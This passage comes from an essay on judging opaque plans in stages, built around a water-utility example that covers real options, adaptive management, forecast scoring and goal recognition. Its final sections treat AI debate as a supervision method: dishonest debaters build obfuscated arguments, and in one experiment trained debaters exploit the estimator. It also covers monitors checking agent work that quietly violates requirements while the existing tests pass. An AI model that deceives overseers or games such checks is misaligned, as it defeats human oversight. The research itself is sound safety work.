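If the probability of a flaw is 0.3, committing to the whole plan is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and the managers refuse. With the imperfect checkpoint and an exit cost of 10, the plan is worth 15.8, and they accept. Half of the flawed plans raise no alarm, so the managers have a 0.15 chance of completing a flawed plan, compared with zero without the checkpoint, because they would have refused the plan.

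A hundred utilities in this position, each with its own plan, would all begin if they could stage their plans, and none would begin otherwise. On average, 22 would stop at the checkpoint, seven of them by mistake. Of the 78 that went on to the end, 63 would gain 100 units each and 15 would lose 300 each. The hundred together would be better off by 1,580 units, but 15 towns would have a flawed water system that they would not otherwise have had.

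Roberts and Weitzman would regard this as the method working properly. They point out that the chance to review a project makes people more willing to start it, and that this is rational. They are right on the numbers given, but the managers in the example can do little to check their estimates. The managers should not have started if the loss from a flawed plan is above about 405 instead of 300, if the checkpoint catches fewer than about 32% of flawed plans instead of half, or if the probability of a flaw is above about 0.36. People who have just adopted staged execution may well be optimistic about all three.

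The risk is greatest for plans that people accept only because they can review them at a checkpoint. These plans are worse than the ones people would have accepted anyway, and would not be worth starting without the checkpoint. To find out whether staging has made it safer, a government or company would need to count the plans it accepted but would otherwise have refused, as well as the flawed plans it stopped.

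### Do the operators really hold an option?

All these calculations assume that managers stop when stopping is better. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal questioned this assumption in their 2004 paper *What Is Not a Real Option*. They argue that paying in instalments gives a company flexibility only if it will actually abandon the project when the news is bad, so a series of investments is not automatically a real option.

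Someone who owns an option on a share has several advantages over a manager developing a new product. The option has an expiry date, the share has a market price, and the owner can't do anything to make the company more valuable. The manager usually has no fixed date for giving up and no market price to consult, and can always try to improve the product. Adner and Levinthal think this makes it impossible to prove failure. If a technology misses its target, the company learns only that it could not reach the target with that much time and money. More time, a different design or another group of customers might still work. At one high-technology company, the staff had a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

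Adner and Levinthal recommend that companies restrict a project's scope at the start, with strict deadlines and criteria for success. A *stop condition*, which is an observation fixed in advance that obliges the operators to halt or reconsider, does part of this. They admit that such rules may end a project that has failed at its original purpose but could have turned up something better. But they warn that options reasoning can justify investments that an ordinary calculation would reject, and that these may destroy value if the company does not stop when it is supposed to. For example, if managers at the utility with a flaw probability of 0.3 ignore every alarm, the plan is worth −20, the same as without a checkpoint. They have to act on at least 56% of alarms for the plan to be worth starting.

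In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, the longest of several replies in the same journal, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argue that this definition is much too narrow. In their view, a company also has flexibility if it can change a project's scale, redirect it or use the results for something else. Criteria fixed at the start reflect only what people knew then, and the purpose of going in stages is to learn. They describe a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, assuming that millions of devices would be using it within three years. After Rita McGrath advised the team, it started with small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the project into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less. McGrath and colleagues attribute many famous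 business disasters to managers who launched projects at full speed without disciplined options reasoning.

Other replies were more hopeful about people's ability to stop. *Real options pricing and organizations* (Kogut and Kulatilaka, 2004) suggests that organisations develop rules of thumb to counter their biases, because those that ignore valuable options do badly over time. *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?* (Zardkoohi, 2004) argues that people keep funding failing projects mostly in organisations that are regulated or not run for profit, and that rigid deadlines are a mistake when returns are volatile. This argument offers little reassurance to a regulated water utility. Adner and Levinthal's answer to the critics, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), objects that they had treated a real trade-off as a problem of implementation. Rules that make it easy to abandon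 a project also make it harder to follow up unexpected discoveries, and better management does not remove that conflict.

Both sides have a point about companies, but the narrower definition suits opaque plans better. McGrath's team could redesign the Bluetooth project because it knew what it was trying to sell and to whom. Operators who don't understand how a plan's stages fit together have less use for the right to redirect it, but they can still use the right to stop. A planner that can always suggest one more adjustment also makes failure even harder to prove.

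Later evidence on companies is mixed. Klingebiel and Adner (2015), in *Real Options Logic Revisited*, separated three habits that researchers often treat as one: investing in sequence, starting small, and moving money between projects as results come in. Companies that invested in sequence had higher sales of new products. Starting small and moving money had no significant effect separately, but companies did better if they practised both or neither than if they practised only one. After accounting for these effects, the study found no significant advantage for companies that followed options logic as a whole. The result for investing in sequence gives some support to working in stages, though sales of new products are a very different measure from the soundness of a water system. A review by Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, reports that questions remain about the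 strategic value of real options and when to use them.

The two sides also disagree about how well options analysis works when people don't know the probabilities. Adner and Levinthal think it suits what the economist Frank Knight called risk, where people know the probabilities, better than what he called uncertainty, where they don't. McGrath and colleagues reply that people who know the probabilities could manage with conventional methods, and that options reasoning is attractive because it helps with judgement under uncertainty. For the utility, both claims are partly right. Nobody there can say whether the probability of a flaw is 0.2 or 0.3, and the decision to begin may depend on it. But the managers can still learn from the stopping rule that a rise in the exit cost calls for stronger evidence, and they can ask before each stage what evidence could be strong enough.

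### When the evidence is noisy

Adner and Levinthal's managers may know that a project is going badly and still be unable to end it. Hart Posen, Michael Leiblein and John Chen study managers who can't be sure how a project is going. In standard options theory, people don't know what an asset will be worth in the future, but they can look up its price when they have to decide. A drug company that has finished a large clinical trial has no such price and can only estimate what the results imply for profits.

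The 2014 version of their work adds this second kind of uncertainty to the standard formula for pricing share options. A simulated company starts with a project worth 1 and can later pay about 1.28 to go ahead in full. It observes the project's true value plus a random error, adjusts its earlier estimate by the right amount, and then decides whether to go ahead. The option is always worth less than the standard formula gives, and it loses more value as the errors grow. Companies that adjust their estimates too slowly do worse still. This may explain other researchers' finding that managers who use options methods tend to overvalue uncertain projects.

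In these simulations, companies lose more by abandoning good projects than by completing bad ones. A company that goes ahead by mistake can lose at most the 1.28 it pays for the last step, but there is no upper limit to what it can miss by stopping. The utility's managers have the opposite problem, because their gains are limited to somewhat lower running costs, while their losses could include a summer without enough water. Methods developed for investors who hope for a rare large success therefore need care when used to avoid a rare large failure.

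The published version, *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2018), goes further. In its model, greater uncertainty can reduce the value of an option so much that a company does better to commit to one course than to remain flexible. A checkpoint can leave operators worse off if it requires money, causes delay, or produces evidence that they misread. Otherwise it can't harm them, because they can ignore it and continue.

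The utility's managers could easily make such a mistake. Suppose the flaw probability is again 0.2 and the exit cost 10, but the alarm sounds for 50% of flawed plans and 40% of sound ones. An alarm then raises the probability of a flaw to only about 0.24, below the 0.275 threshold for stopping. Managers who stop anyway because it feels cautious will gain 13.8 on average, while those who commit to the whole plan at the start and hold no review will average 20.

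The higher the exit cost, the better the alarm has to be. At an exit cost of 10, the managers should act on it only if flawed plans set it off more than about 1.5 times as often as sound ones. The ratio has to be more than 4 at an exit cost of 100, and more than 12 at 200.

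## Can each stage teach the operators whether the plan is sound?

An alarm at a checkpoint is useful only if the operators know which results should trigger it. The water utility's managers would need some idea of how the meter readings and energy bills would look under a sound plan and under a flawed one. People who manage fisheries and rivers have a similar problem, because they too have to act on systems they only partly understand. Since the 1970s, some of them have tried to choose actions whose results show how the system works, an approach they call *adaptive management*.

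### Management as an experiment

The ecologist C. S. Holling edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), the book that launched the method. It treated the study of a project's environmental effects as a guide to designing the project. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who worked with Holling, developed the idea in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He argued that people would come to understand fish and wildlife by managing them as a continuing experiment, rather than through basic research or ecological theory.

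The managers first write down two or more models of the system, each precise enough to make predictions. They look for an action for which the models predict different results, take it, and monitor what happens. They then put more trust in the model that predicted better and choose the next action accordingly.

What a stage can teach depends on the action taken, as a case from British Columbia shows. From the mid-1970s, fewer of the young coho and chinook salmon from the province's hatcheries survived at sea. The hatcheries were releasing more fish, which may have crowded the ocean, but ocean temperatures and currents also changed over the same years. Walters (1997) uses such cases in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* to argue that several models can fit the past equally well and still make "violently different predictions" about a new policy, because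 the possible causes changed at the same time. More years of the same policy may not distinguish between the models. Cutting hatchery releases might, but Walters put the cost at $10 million to $100 million a year in lost catches.

In *passive* adaptive management, managers act on whichever model looks best and revise it as results come in. In *active* adaptive management, they choose some actions partly to learn from them, and accept worse results for a while.

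Suppose the managers think there is a 0.4 chance that crowding is causing the poor survival. Cutting releases would reduce the catch by 4 units a year for five years, whatever the cause. If crowding is the cause, catches would then be 3 units a year higher for the next twenty years. Otherwise, the managers would return to the old policy. Passive managers act on the more likely explanation, the changing ocean, and keep releasing fish. Each year's poor survival then fits both explanations, so they may never find out which is right. Active managers cut releases, which gains 4 units on average (0.4 × 60 − 20) but has a 0.6 chance of losing 20.

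If they count future catches as worth 3% less for each year of delay, as economists often do, the average gain of 4 becomes a loss of about 3. Walters says that management experiments seldom look worthwhile at that discount rate or higher, because the present generation bears the losses and the next one benefits.

The passive form makes sense when more information would do little to improve decisions, as Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) point out in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. They also report that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from the active form. Walters and Holling (1990) used "passive" for improving a single model and "active" for testing several at once.

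### Thirty years of duck counts

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has run the best-documented programme of this kind since 1995. It sets the rules for duck hunting every year, and for mallards in the middle of the continent it long relied on four competing models. Two assumed that deaths from hunting add to deaths from other causes. The other two assumed that a fall in deaths from other causes partly offsets deaths from hunting. Within each pair, one model assumed that crowding reduces breeding strongly, and the other weakly. Each model predicted the next breeding population, and when the survey results arrived, the service shifted weight towards the models that had come close.

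All four models started with equal weights. By 2019 the two with weak crowding effects had more than 99% of the total weight, but the models in which hunting deaths add to other deaths had only 72%. Over 24 annual updates, the odds on the hunting question shifted by an average of about 4% a year.

The weights only rank the models on the list. All four underestimated how much the population would change between 1998 and 1999, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took as a possible sign that the models had left out something important. The service also warns that a model can predict the population well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it assumes. The pandemic prevented the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so the service could not update the weights. It now re-estimates its population models from new data every year, according to its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024).

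### How often people have managed to do it

Few programmes have lasted this long or kept such clear records. In the twenty years to 1997, Walters took part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. By 2007 there had been more than 100 attempts across the field. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counts most of them as failures because nobody carried out an experiment, and reports serious monitoring problems in the few cases where somebody did.

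Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature instead. They found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in relevant fields, but only 61 in which researchers claimed to put it into practice. These described 54 projects, of which 27 came with quantitative results. Researchers compared the results with an underlying model of the system in just 13 projects, most of which had run for ten years or less. The true number may be higher, because Westgate and colleagues could not find projects that nobody had written up, and another 58 articles described projects that were still starting.

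Walters's explanations have little to do with the logic of the method. In seven of his cases, the agencies kept building more detailed models, apparently believing that enough detail would replace field tests. He thought this was a mistake, partly because each added detail needs a number that the available data support poorly. Elsewhere, people objected to the cost, or defended research programmes and management arrangements that an experiment might threaten. Some disputes were about values. In the Florida Everglades, an experiment in restoring natural flows might have harmed the snail kite, a rare bird of prey that had done well under the existing water controls. In a later review, Walters blamed underfunded monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a programme.

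In a more recent review, *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025) describe a partial success. They still call working examples extremely rare, but examine one that began in South Africa's Kruger National Park in the 1990s and later spread to Australia. All three have worked in the programme, which they credit with building trust and giving managers clear objectives. They also report problems with the part that matters most for learning. Managers in South Africa's parks were supposed to set thresholds for ecological measurements that would prompt them to act or investigate, but found it overwhelming to do this for every issue and avoided it. They also struggled to adapt old monitoring programmes to new objectives, and seem to have received little or no response from higher authorities to their quarterly and annual reports.

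### The Grand Canyon floods

When Glen Canyon Dam closed in 1963, it cut off about 95% of the sand that had been reaching the upstream boundary of Grand Canyon National Park, according to *Changes in Sand Storage in the Colorado River*. Without that sand, the river gradually wore away the canyon's sandbars, which serve as campsites and shelter calm backwaters. The dam's managers released nine short artificial floods between 1996 and 2023. The U.S. Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River* explains that the floods are meant to test whether the limited sand that remains can maintain or enlarge the bars.

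The first flood lasted a week, and the bars grew within days. But much of the new sand came from the lower parts of existing bars. Scientists had expected most of it to come from the riverbed, where they thought sand from the tributaries had been building up for years. They concluded that the river carries this sand away much sooner, so managers began to time floods to follow fresh deliveries from the tributaries.

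The gains from later floods were easy to measure soon afterwards. *2008 High-flow experiment at Glen Canyon Dam* (2010) compares 116 locations at 86 sites one month before and one month after the flood of March 2008, and finds that the total area of backwater habitat grew by at least 30%. The longer-term effects are harder to judge. Grams (2019), in *Sandbar deposition caused by high-flow experiments on the Colorado River*, explains that the dam's ordinary operation speeds up the erosion of the bars, because flows are higher through the year and rise and fall daily to generate electricity. Hazel, Kaplinski and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-decadal sandbar response to flow management downstream from a large dam*, report that the lasting benefit also depends on how plants have colonised each type of bar. A progress report by Grams (2025), *Riverbed and sandbar response to dam operations and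 high-flow experiments*, notes that success has varied along the river. Thirty years after the first flood, Grams, Kaplinski and colleagues (2026), in *Riverbed and Sandbar Response to Glen Canyon Dam Operations and High-Flow Experiments*, were still presenting results as preliminary.

Progress has been slow partly because there is only one canyon. Westgate and colleagues point out that the managers have essentially one treatment, releasing water from the dam, and one place to apply it. With no second canyon for comparison, scientists have to ask which of several models best explains what happened after each release. The water utility would have the same difficulty because it has only one network.

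### Forecasts in place of a model

The scientists in the Grand Canyon could learn from the source of the sand because they had expected a different one. The utility's managers have no such expectations, so if the pumps use 6% less electricity under the new scheduling system, the managers can't tell whether a sound plan would produce that result at this point.

The operators can check the planner's predictions without understanding how it made them. Before each stage, the planner should give dated, measurable forecasts, each with a probability, and the operators should score them at the checkpoint. The operators could also ask for the planner's model of the network, but they would be no better able to judge the model than the plan.

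Each forecast should be specific enough that anyone can check whether it was right. "From April to June the pumps will use at least 8% less electricity per cubic metre than a year earlier" meets this test, while "Energy use will improve" is too vague. The operators should also agree beforehand what happens to a forecast if the crews finish late or do the work differently. It is better for the operators to choose the questions than for the planner to, and some questions should concern things that later stages depend on. The operators also need other forecasts to compare with the planner's, from their own engineers or from a simple rule such as "the same as last year", because a planner deserves little credit for predicting what everyone expected.

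A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. The rule rewards honest probabilities. A forecaster whose real estimate is p but who states r should expect a score of

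p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when r equals p. This holds only if the forecaster aims for a good score and cannot influence the event.

Take the third stage of the utility's plan, in which engineers move pump scheduling to the new system. They finish at the end of March, and the checkpoint is in October. Before the work began, the planner and the utility's engineers each gave a probability for five events:

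| Event | Planner | Engineers | Did it happen? | Planner's score | Engineers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps use at least 8% less electricity per cubic metre, April to June | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| No district has low pressure for more than an hour, April to June | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Fewer than 40 mains burst, April to September | 0.7 | 0.5 | No, 46 did | 0.49 | 0.25 |
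| Old works supplies under 10% of the water on the busiest day of summer | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Reservoirs are at least 70% full on 30 September | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.118** | **0.206** |

The planner did better overall, but only because of the forecast about the old works. Without that forecast, the averages would be about 0.138 for the planner and 0.135 for the engineers. It is also the most informative of the five forecasts, because the planner and the engineers disagreed about it most and the next stage is to close those works. The burst mains deserve attention too. An event with a probability of 0.7 fails to happen 30% of the time, so one miss proves little, but a lower energy bill can hide the harm from extra bursts.

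Five forecasts are little evidence. Suppose a planner gives each of five events a probability of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. It will still get all five right about 17% of the time. With twenty such forecasts, its chance of getting at least eighteen right is under 4%. Both figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but the utility's don't. A cool, wet summer would reduce demand and fill the reservoirs, which alone could make several of these forecasts come true.

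The managers could also borrow from the active form by shutting the old works for two weeks in July, with staff ready to restart it, before closing it for good. They would first ask the planner and the engineers to forecast the pressure in each district. The trial would require extra pumping and might bring complaints, but it would directly test the point on which the two sides disagree while the managers could still reopen the works within hours.

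### What a good record supports

If the planner's forecasts are accurate over several stages, the managers have reason to think it can predict the near-term results of its own steps. They can use its figures to plan staffing and budgets, and treat a large error as a sign that something has changed. If the forecasts are often wrong, the managers have reason to distrust later ones too, unless some unusual event explains the errors.

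A good forecasting record doesn't show that the managers will want the plan's final result, because forecasts are scored on accuracy, whether or not the outcome is welcome. A planner could predict precisely how fast its plan will run down the drought reserve, but the managers would learn this only if they had asked about the reserve. They should therefore request forecasts of the harms they fear as well as the plan's promised benefits. Even then, sound and flawed plans can look alike in their early stages, and a planner could forecast either kind accurately.

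A good record also doesn't show that distant forecasts are as reliable as near ones, because the two may depend on different processes. Walters notes that some effects of a flood on the Grand Canyon's sand appear within days or weeks, whereas animal populations rarely respond fully in less than a decade or two. In his experience, connecting the fast physical changes to the slow biological ones was the hardest technical problem in building such models. Sometimes the slow process is almost invisible at first. After a landslide nearly eliminated pink salmon from the upper Fraser River in British Columbia, people saw a few thousand in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s. By the late 1980s, several million were returning to the upper tributaries.

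Long-range forecasts also combine quantities that early results may not test. Walters gives the example of multiplying the number of eggs by the survival rate at each stage of life to predict how many young fish each adult will produce. If one rate is twice its true value, the prediction will be too, even if every other figure is accurate. The utility's supply in a dry year similarly depends on customers' demand, the condition of the network and the amount of water that reaches the reservoirs. The first three stages test the planner's figures for demand and the network, but provide almost no evidence about how much water will reach the reservoirs in a drought.

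The managers could ask the planner to reproduce the reservoir levels of an earlier drought from the rainfall and demand of the time. A bad answer would be stronger evidence against the planner than a good answer would be for it, because the planner may already have had those levels in its data, and because several models can fit the same drought but make different predictions about what will happen once the old works has closed.

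## What can a checkpoint reveal about a plan no one can evaluate?

A checkpoint result's *likelihood ratio* affects how much managers should change their estimate of the chance that the plan is flawed. This ratio is the probability of the result if the plan is flawed, divided by its probability if the plan is sound.

To use the ratio, the managers turn their probability of a flaw into odds and multiply the odds by the ratio. A probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The imperfect alarm in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so it raises the odds to 1.25, which corresponds to the same probability as before, 0.56. A result with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds at 0.25.

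### When sound and flawed plans start the same way

Suppose two utilities carry out the same five-stage plan, but only one has hills above its reservoirs that yield enough water in a drought. The other's hills yield less than the planner assumed, so its towns will run short in the first bad drought after the old works closes. Until then, the meters, the contract and the pumps perform equally well at both utilities, so every result at the first three checkpoints has a likelihood ratio of 1. Managers who began with a 0.2 probability of a flaw still have a 0.2 probability after three successful stages, even if the pumps saved twice as much electricity as the planner promised.

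Most plans could fail in more than one way, and early stages may rule out some of these. Suppose the 0.2 probability of a flaw is made up of a 0.1 probability that the planner is wrong about demand or the network, an error the first three stages would certainly expose, and a 0.1 probability that it is wrong about drought supply. After three clean checkpoints, the probability of a flaw is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. More good results from those stages cannot lower it further.

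Weak evidence can also add up if each checkpoint provides new information. If a clean review is 90% likely for a sound plan and 80% likely for a flawed one, one clean review lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.2 to about 0.18, and three lower it to about 0.15. But if all three reviews depend on the same mild summer, the managers' estimate should stay close to 0.18.

### Measuring how long two plans look alike

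Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions, can calculate how long two courses of action can look the same. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) gives the example of airport officials who want to know as early as possible whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates. The paper defines *worst-case distinctiveness* as the largest number of steps a passenger can take before her goal becomes clear.

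Their example is a small grid, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives coordinates for it. An agent starts at (2,0), in the middle of the bottom row, and moves one cell at a time. Its two possible goals are the top corners, (0,4) and (4,4). The shortest route to either goal takes six steps, four up and two sideways. An agent that goes straight up for four steps is still on a shortest route to both goals. It doesn't have to turn until the fifth step, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

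Adding a barrier between (2,0) and (2,1) forces the agent to step left or right first, which reveals its goal immediately. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and both routes still take six steps. Keren and colleagues require that a redesign not lengthen the shortest routes. Among the designs that meet this requirement and reveal the goal earliest, they prefer the one with the fewest changes.

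In a larger environment, nobody can find the worst case by eye. The 2014 method gives an ordinary planning program two imaginary agents, one for each goal, and a small discount for every step they take together, so the program keeps them together as long as it can. The discount must be small enough that neither agent gains by leaving its shortest route, which in the grid means less than a sixth of a step.

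These calculations need a complete model of the environment and a list of every possible goal. The 2014 version also assumes that agents take shortest routes, that actions always have the expected result, and that the officials can see every step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, relax two of these assumptions, and the single barrier no longer works so well:

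| Situation in the grid | Worst-case distinctiveness | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a shortest route, officials see everything | 4 | 0 with one barrier |
| Agent may waste up to two steps | 6, with or without the one barrier | 0 with three barriers |
| Some cells have no sensor, one barrier in place | 1 | 0 with an extra sensor |

The officials in these examples want to know where the agent is going. Pozanco and colleagues also consider officials who want to know its route. Those officials have to remove three moves from the grid instead of one, so that only one shortest route to each goal remains. The utility's problem is more like the second problem, because a sound plan and a flawed plan can both aim for cheaper water.

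The managers can ask how many stages would pass before a particular flaw produced different results. All five would pass before the drought flaw did, so every checkpoint comes too early. The managers can detect it sooner in the same ways as the airport officials. Before signing the contract, they could draw down one small reservoir to the level it would reach in a drought and measure how fast it refills, or they could install flow gauges on the streams that feed it. Suppose a poor result from such a trial has a probability of 0.6 if the plan is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound. A poor result would raise the probability of a flaw from 0.2 to 0.6, and a good one would lower it to 0.1. Either result would teach the managers more than three successful stages would, and at the point when stopping costs least.

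The guarantee in the grid does not extend to opaque plans. The airport has two sets of gates, but nobody can list all the ways in which such a plan might fail. The managers must have thought of a flaw to work out when it would show. Real results are also noisy, so the difference between a sound plan and a flawed one may never be as clear as the difference between a left turn and a right turn. And the 2019 method assumes that the agent ignores the observer, but a planner with a reason to look good at reviews might not.

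### What a run of successes shows

Medical researchers have to interpret clean records too, when a new drug causes no case of some feared side effect in a trial. If the effect occurs in a proportion p of patients, the probability of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works well for large samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30.

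| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The limit is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies can make a side effect look more common than it is when they use the limit to label it as common or rare.

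Three clean checkpoints, counted as three trials, can't rule out a failure rate of 63%. Even that figure is too optimistic, because the calculation assumes independent trials of the same kind. If crews have fitted meters in 60 districts without damaging a main, the managers can be fairly confident that the rate of damage in similar districts is below 5%. But they have learned nothing about how often utilities run short of water after closing a treatment works, because they have no trials of that.

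Other utilities might provide some. Suppose 150 of them have completed similar plans from the same planner, and none has reported a shortage. The rule gives an upper limit of 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how carefully people looked for harm, how many cases they followed, and for how long. If only ten of the 150 utilities have been through a drought since they finished, the relevant sample is ten and the upper limit is about 26%. If those ten were all in one region and had the same drought, the relevant sample is smaller than ten.

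### Flaws that no single step contains

Inspecting each stage separately can miss a flaw in how the stages combine. Suppose the towns need 100 units of water a day in a drought. Boreholes supply 60 units and the old works 20. The reservoirs supply 45 under the present release rule but only 25 under the new one, because the utility will have used more of their water before the drought.

| | Old works open | Old works closed |
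|---|---|---|
| Present reservoir rule | 125 | 105 |
| New reservoir rule | 105 | 85 |

An engineer who reviews only the closure finds that the towns still have enough water, and so does an engineer who reviews only the new rule. Together the two changes leave the towns 15 units short. If the planner sets out its case as an argument, the flaw is in the step from "each stage is safe" to "the plan is safe". But in a plan with hundreds of assumptions, people may know that something is wrong and still be unable to find it.

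Researchers have studied this problem in *AI debate*, a method of supervision that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer too complicated for a person to judge. They break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the person can check. In a dispute about a large program, for example, the debaters might narrow the question to which version of a code library is in use.

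*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges, often on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. To build one, the debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater assumes the sub-claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has probably assumed several false but reasonable-looking claims and can use them to defend almost any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano call the result an *obfuscated argument*.

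Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but known methods for finding them would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she has no feasible way to tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, since the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

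Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed two honest arguments, and each diagram had about 30 claims before it covered half the argument. At the end points, where the judge has to decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct in an honest argument and nearly always correct in an obfuscated one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the check barely helps the judge tell the two apart.

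A spot check reveals more about a plan when it takes many errors to ruin it. If a plan rests on 200 assumptions and a single false one ruins it, managers who check 20 at random have a 10% chance of finding the false one. If the plan fails only when at least a sixth of the assumptions are false, the same 20 checks will find at least one false assumption in a failing plan about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only when random checks would be likely to expose its flaws, and thought that many important decisions have no such argument.

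### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. In the last round, the error is measured against a human judgement. In earlier rounds, it is measured against the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims.

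Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, and neither side knows which part is false. The estimator gives each part a 1 in 10 chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true part, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error will be about 0.01, so an obfuscated argument hardly helps the prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under these rules and that an estimator can keep a dishonest one from benefiting. The result for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

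*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies find it effective, one mistaken study among the 50 would reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

If a correct argument is not stable, the estimator can defeat it by casting slight doubt on every part. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend as erring on the side of safety. They also had to correct the main theorem because their first definition of stability did not support it. The prover is also restricted to a few sub-claims in each round. The upper limit they prove on the estimator's computation rises about 65,000-fold when the number of sub-claims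 goes from five to ten.

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, which suits training AI systems but is less useful to managers with one plan. The 2026 protocol gives a guarantee for each question. The challenger either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or picks a sub-claim at random by a suitable rule and continues the debate there. If the prover lies about the two-thirds majority, the challenger has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim. With several levels of sub-claims, these chances multiply, so catching a lie in a three-level argument takes on the order of 4³ = 64 debates when ρ is 4, and 50³ = 125,000 when ρ is 50. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so checking a fragile argument takes a lot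 of work under any such protocol.

A theorem about the best strategy doesn't ensure that AI systems will learn it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. They scored the estimator with the Brier score and used larger AI models in place of the human judge. The systems settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than becoming truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game and the training method. But both systems started from a language model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

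The idea of stability may be more useful to the utility's managers than the protocols. If the towns have nine sources of water and need all of them in a drought, the claim that they will have enough has a ρ of 9. If any six are enough, the towns would run short only if four failed at once, and ρ falls to 2.25. Spare capacity therefore makes a plan easier to check as well as safer, but the utility's plan saves money largely by removing it.

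### When the records mislead

So far the managers have known what happened at each stage and have only had to interpret it. When AI agents help carry out the plan, the managers may not know what happened. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models acting as monitors could find the important decisions in software work done by agents.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 software projects that had detailed written requirements. Each change made the program violate its requirements, but the project's existing tests still passed. For example, one program was supposed to count only exactly correct answers, but the altered version also counted answers with a similar meaning, which changed what its score measured. They confirmed each of the 500 changes with a new test that the original program passed and the altered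 one failed.

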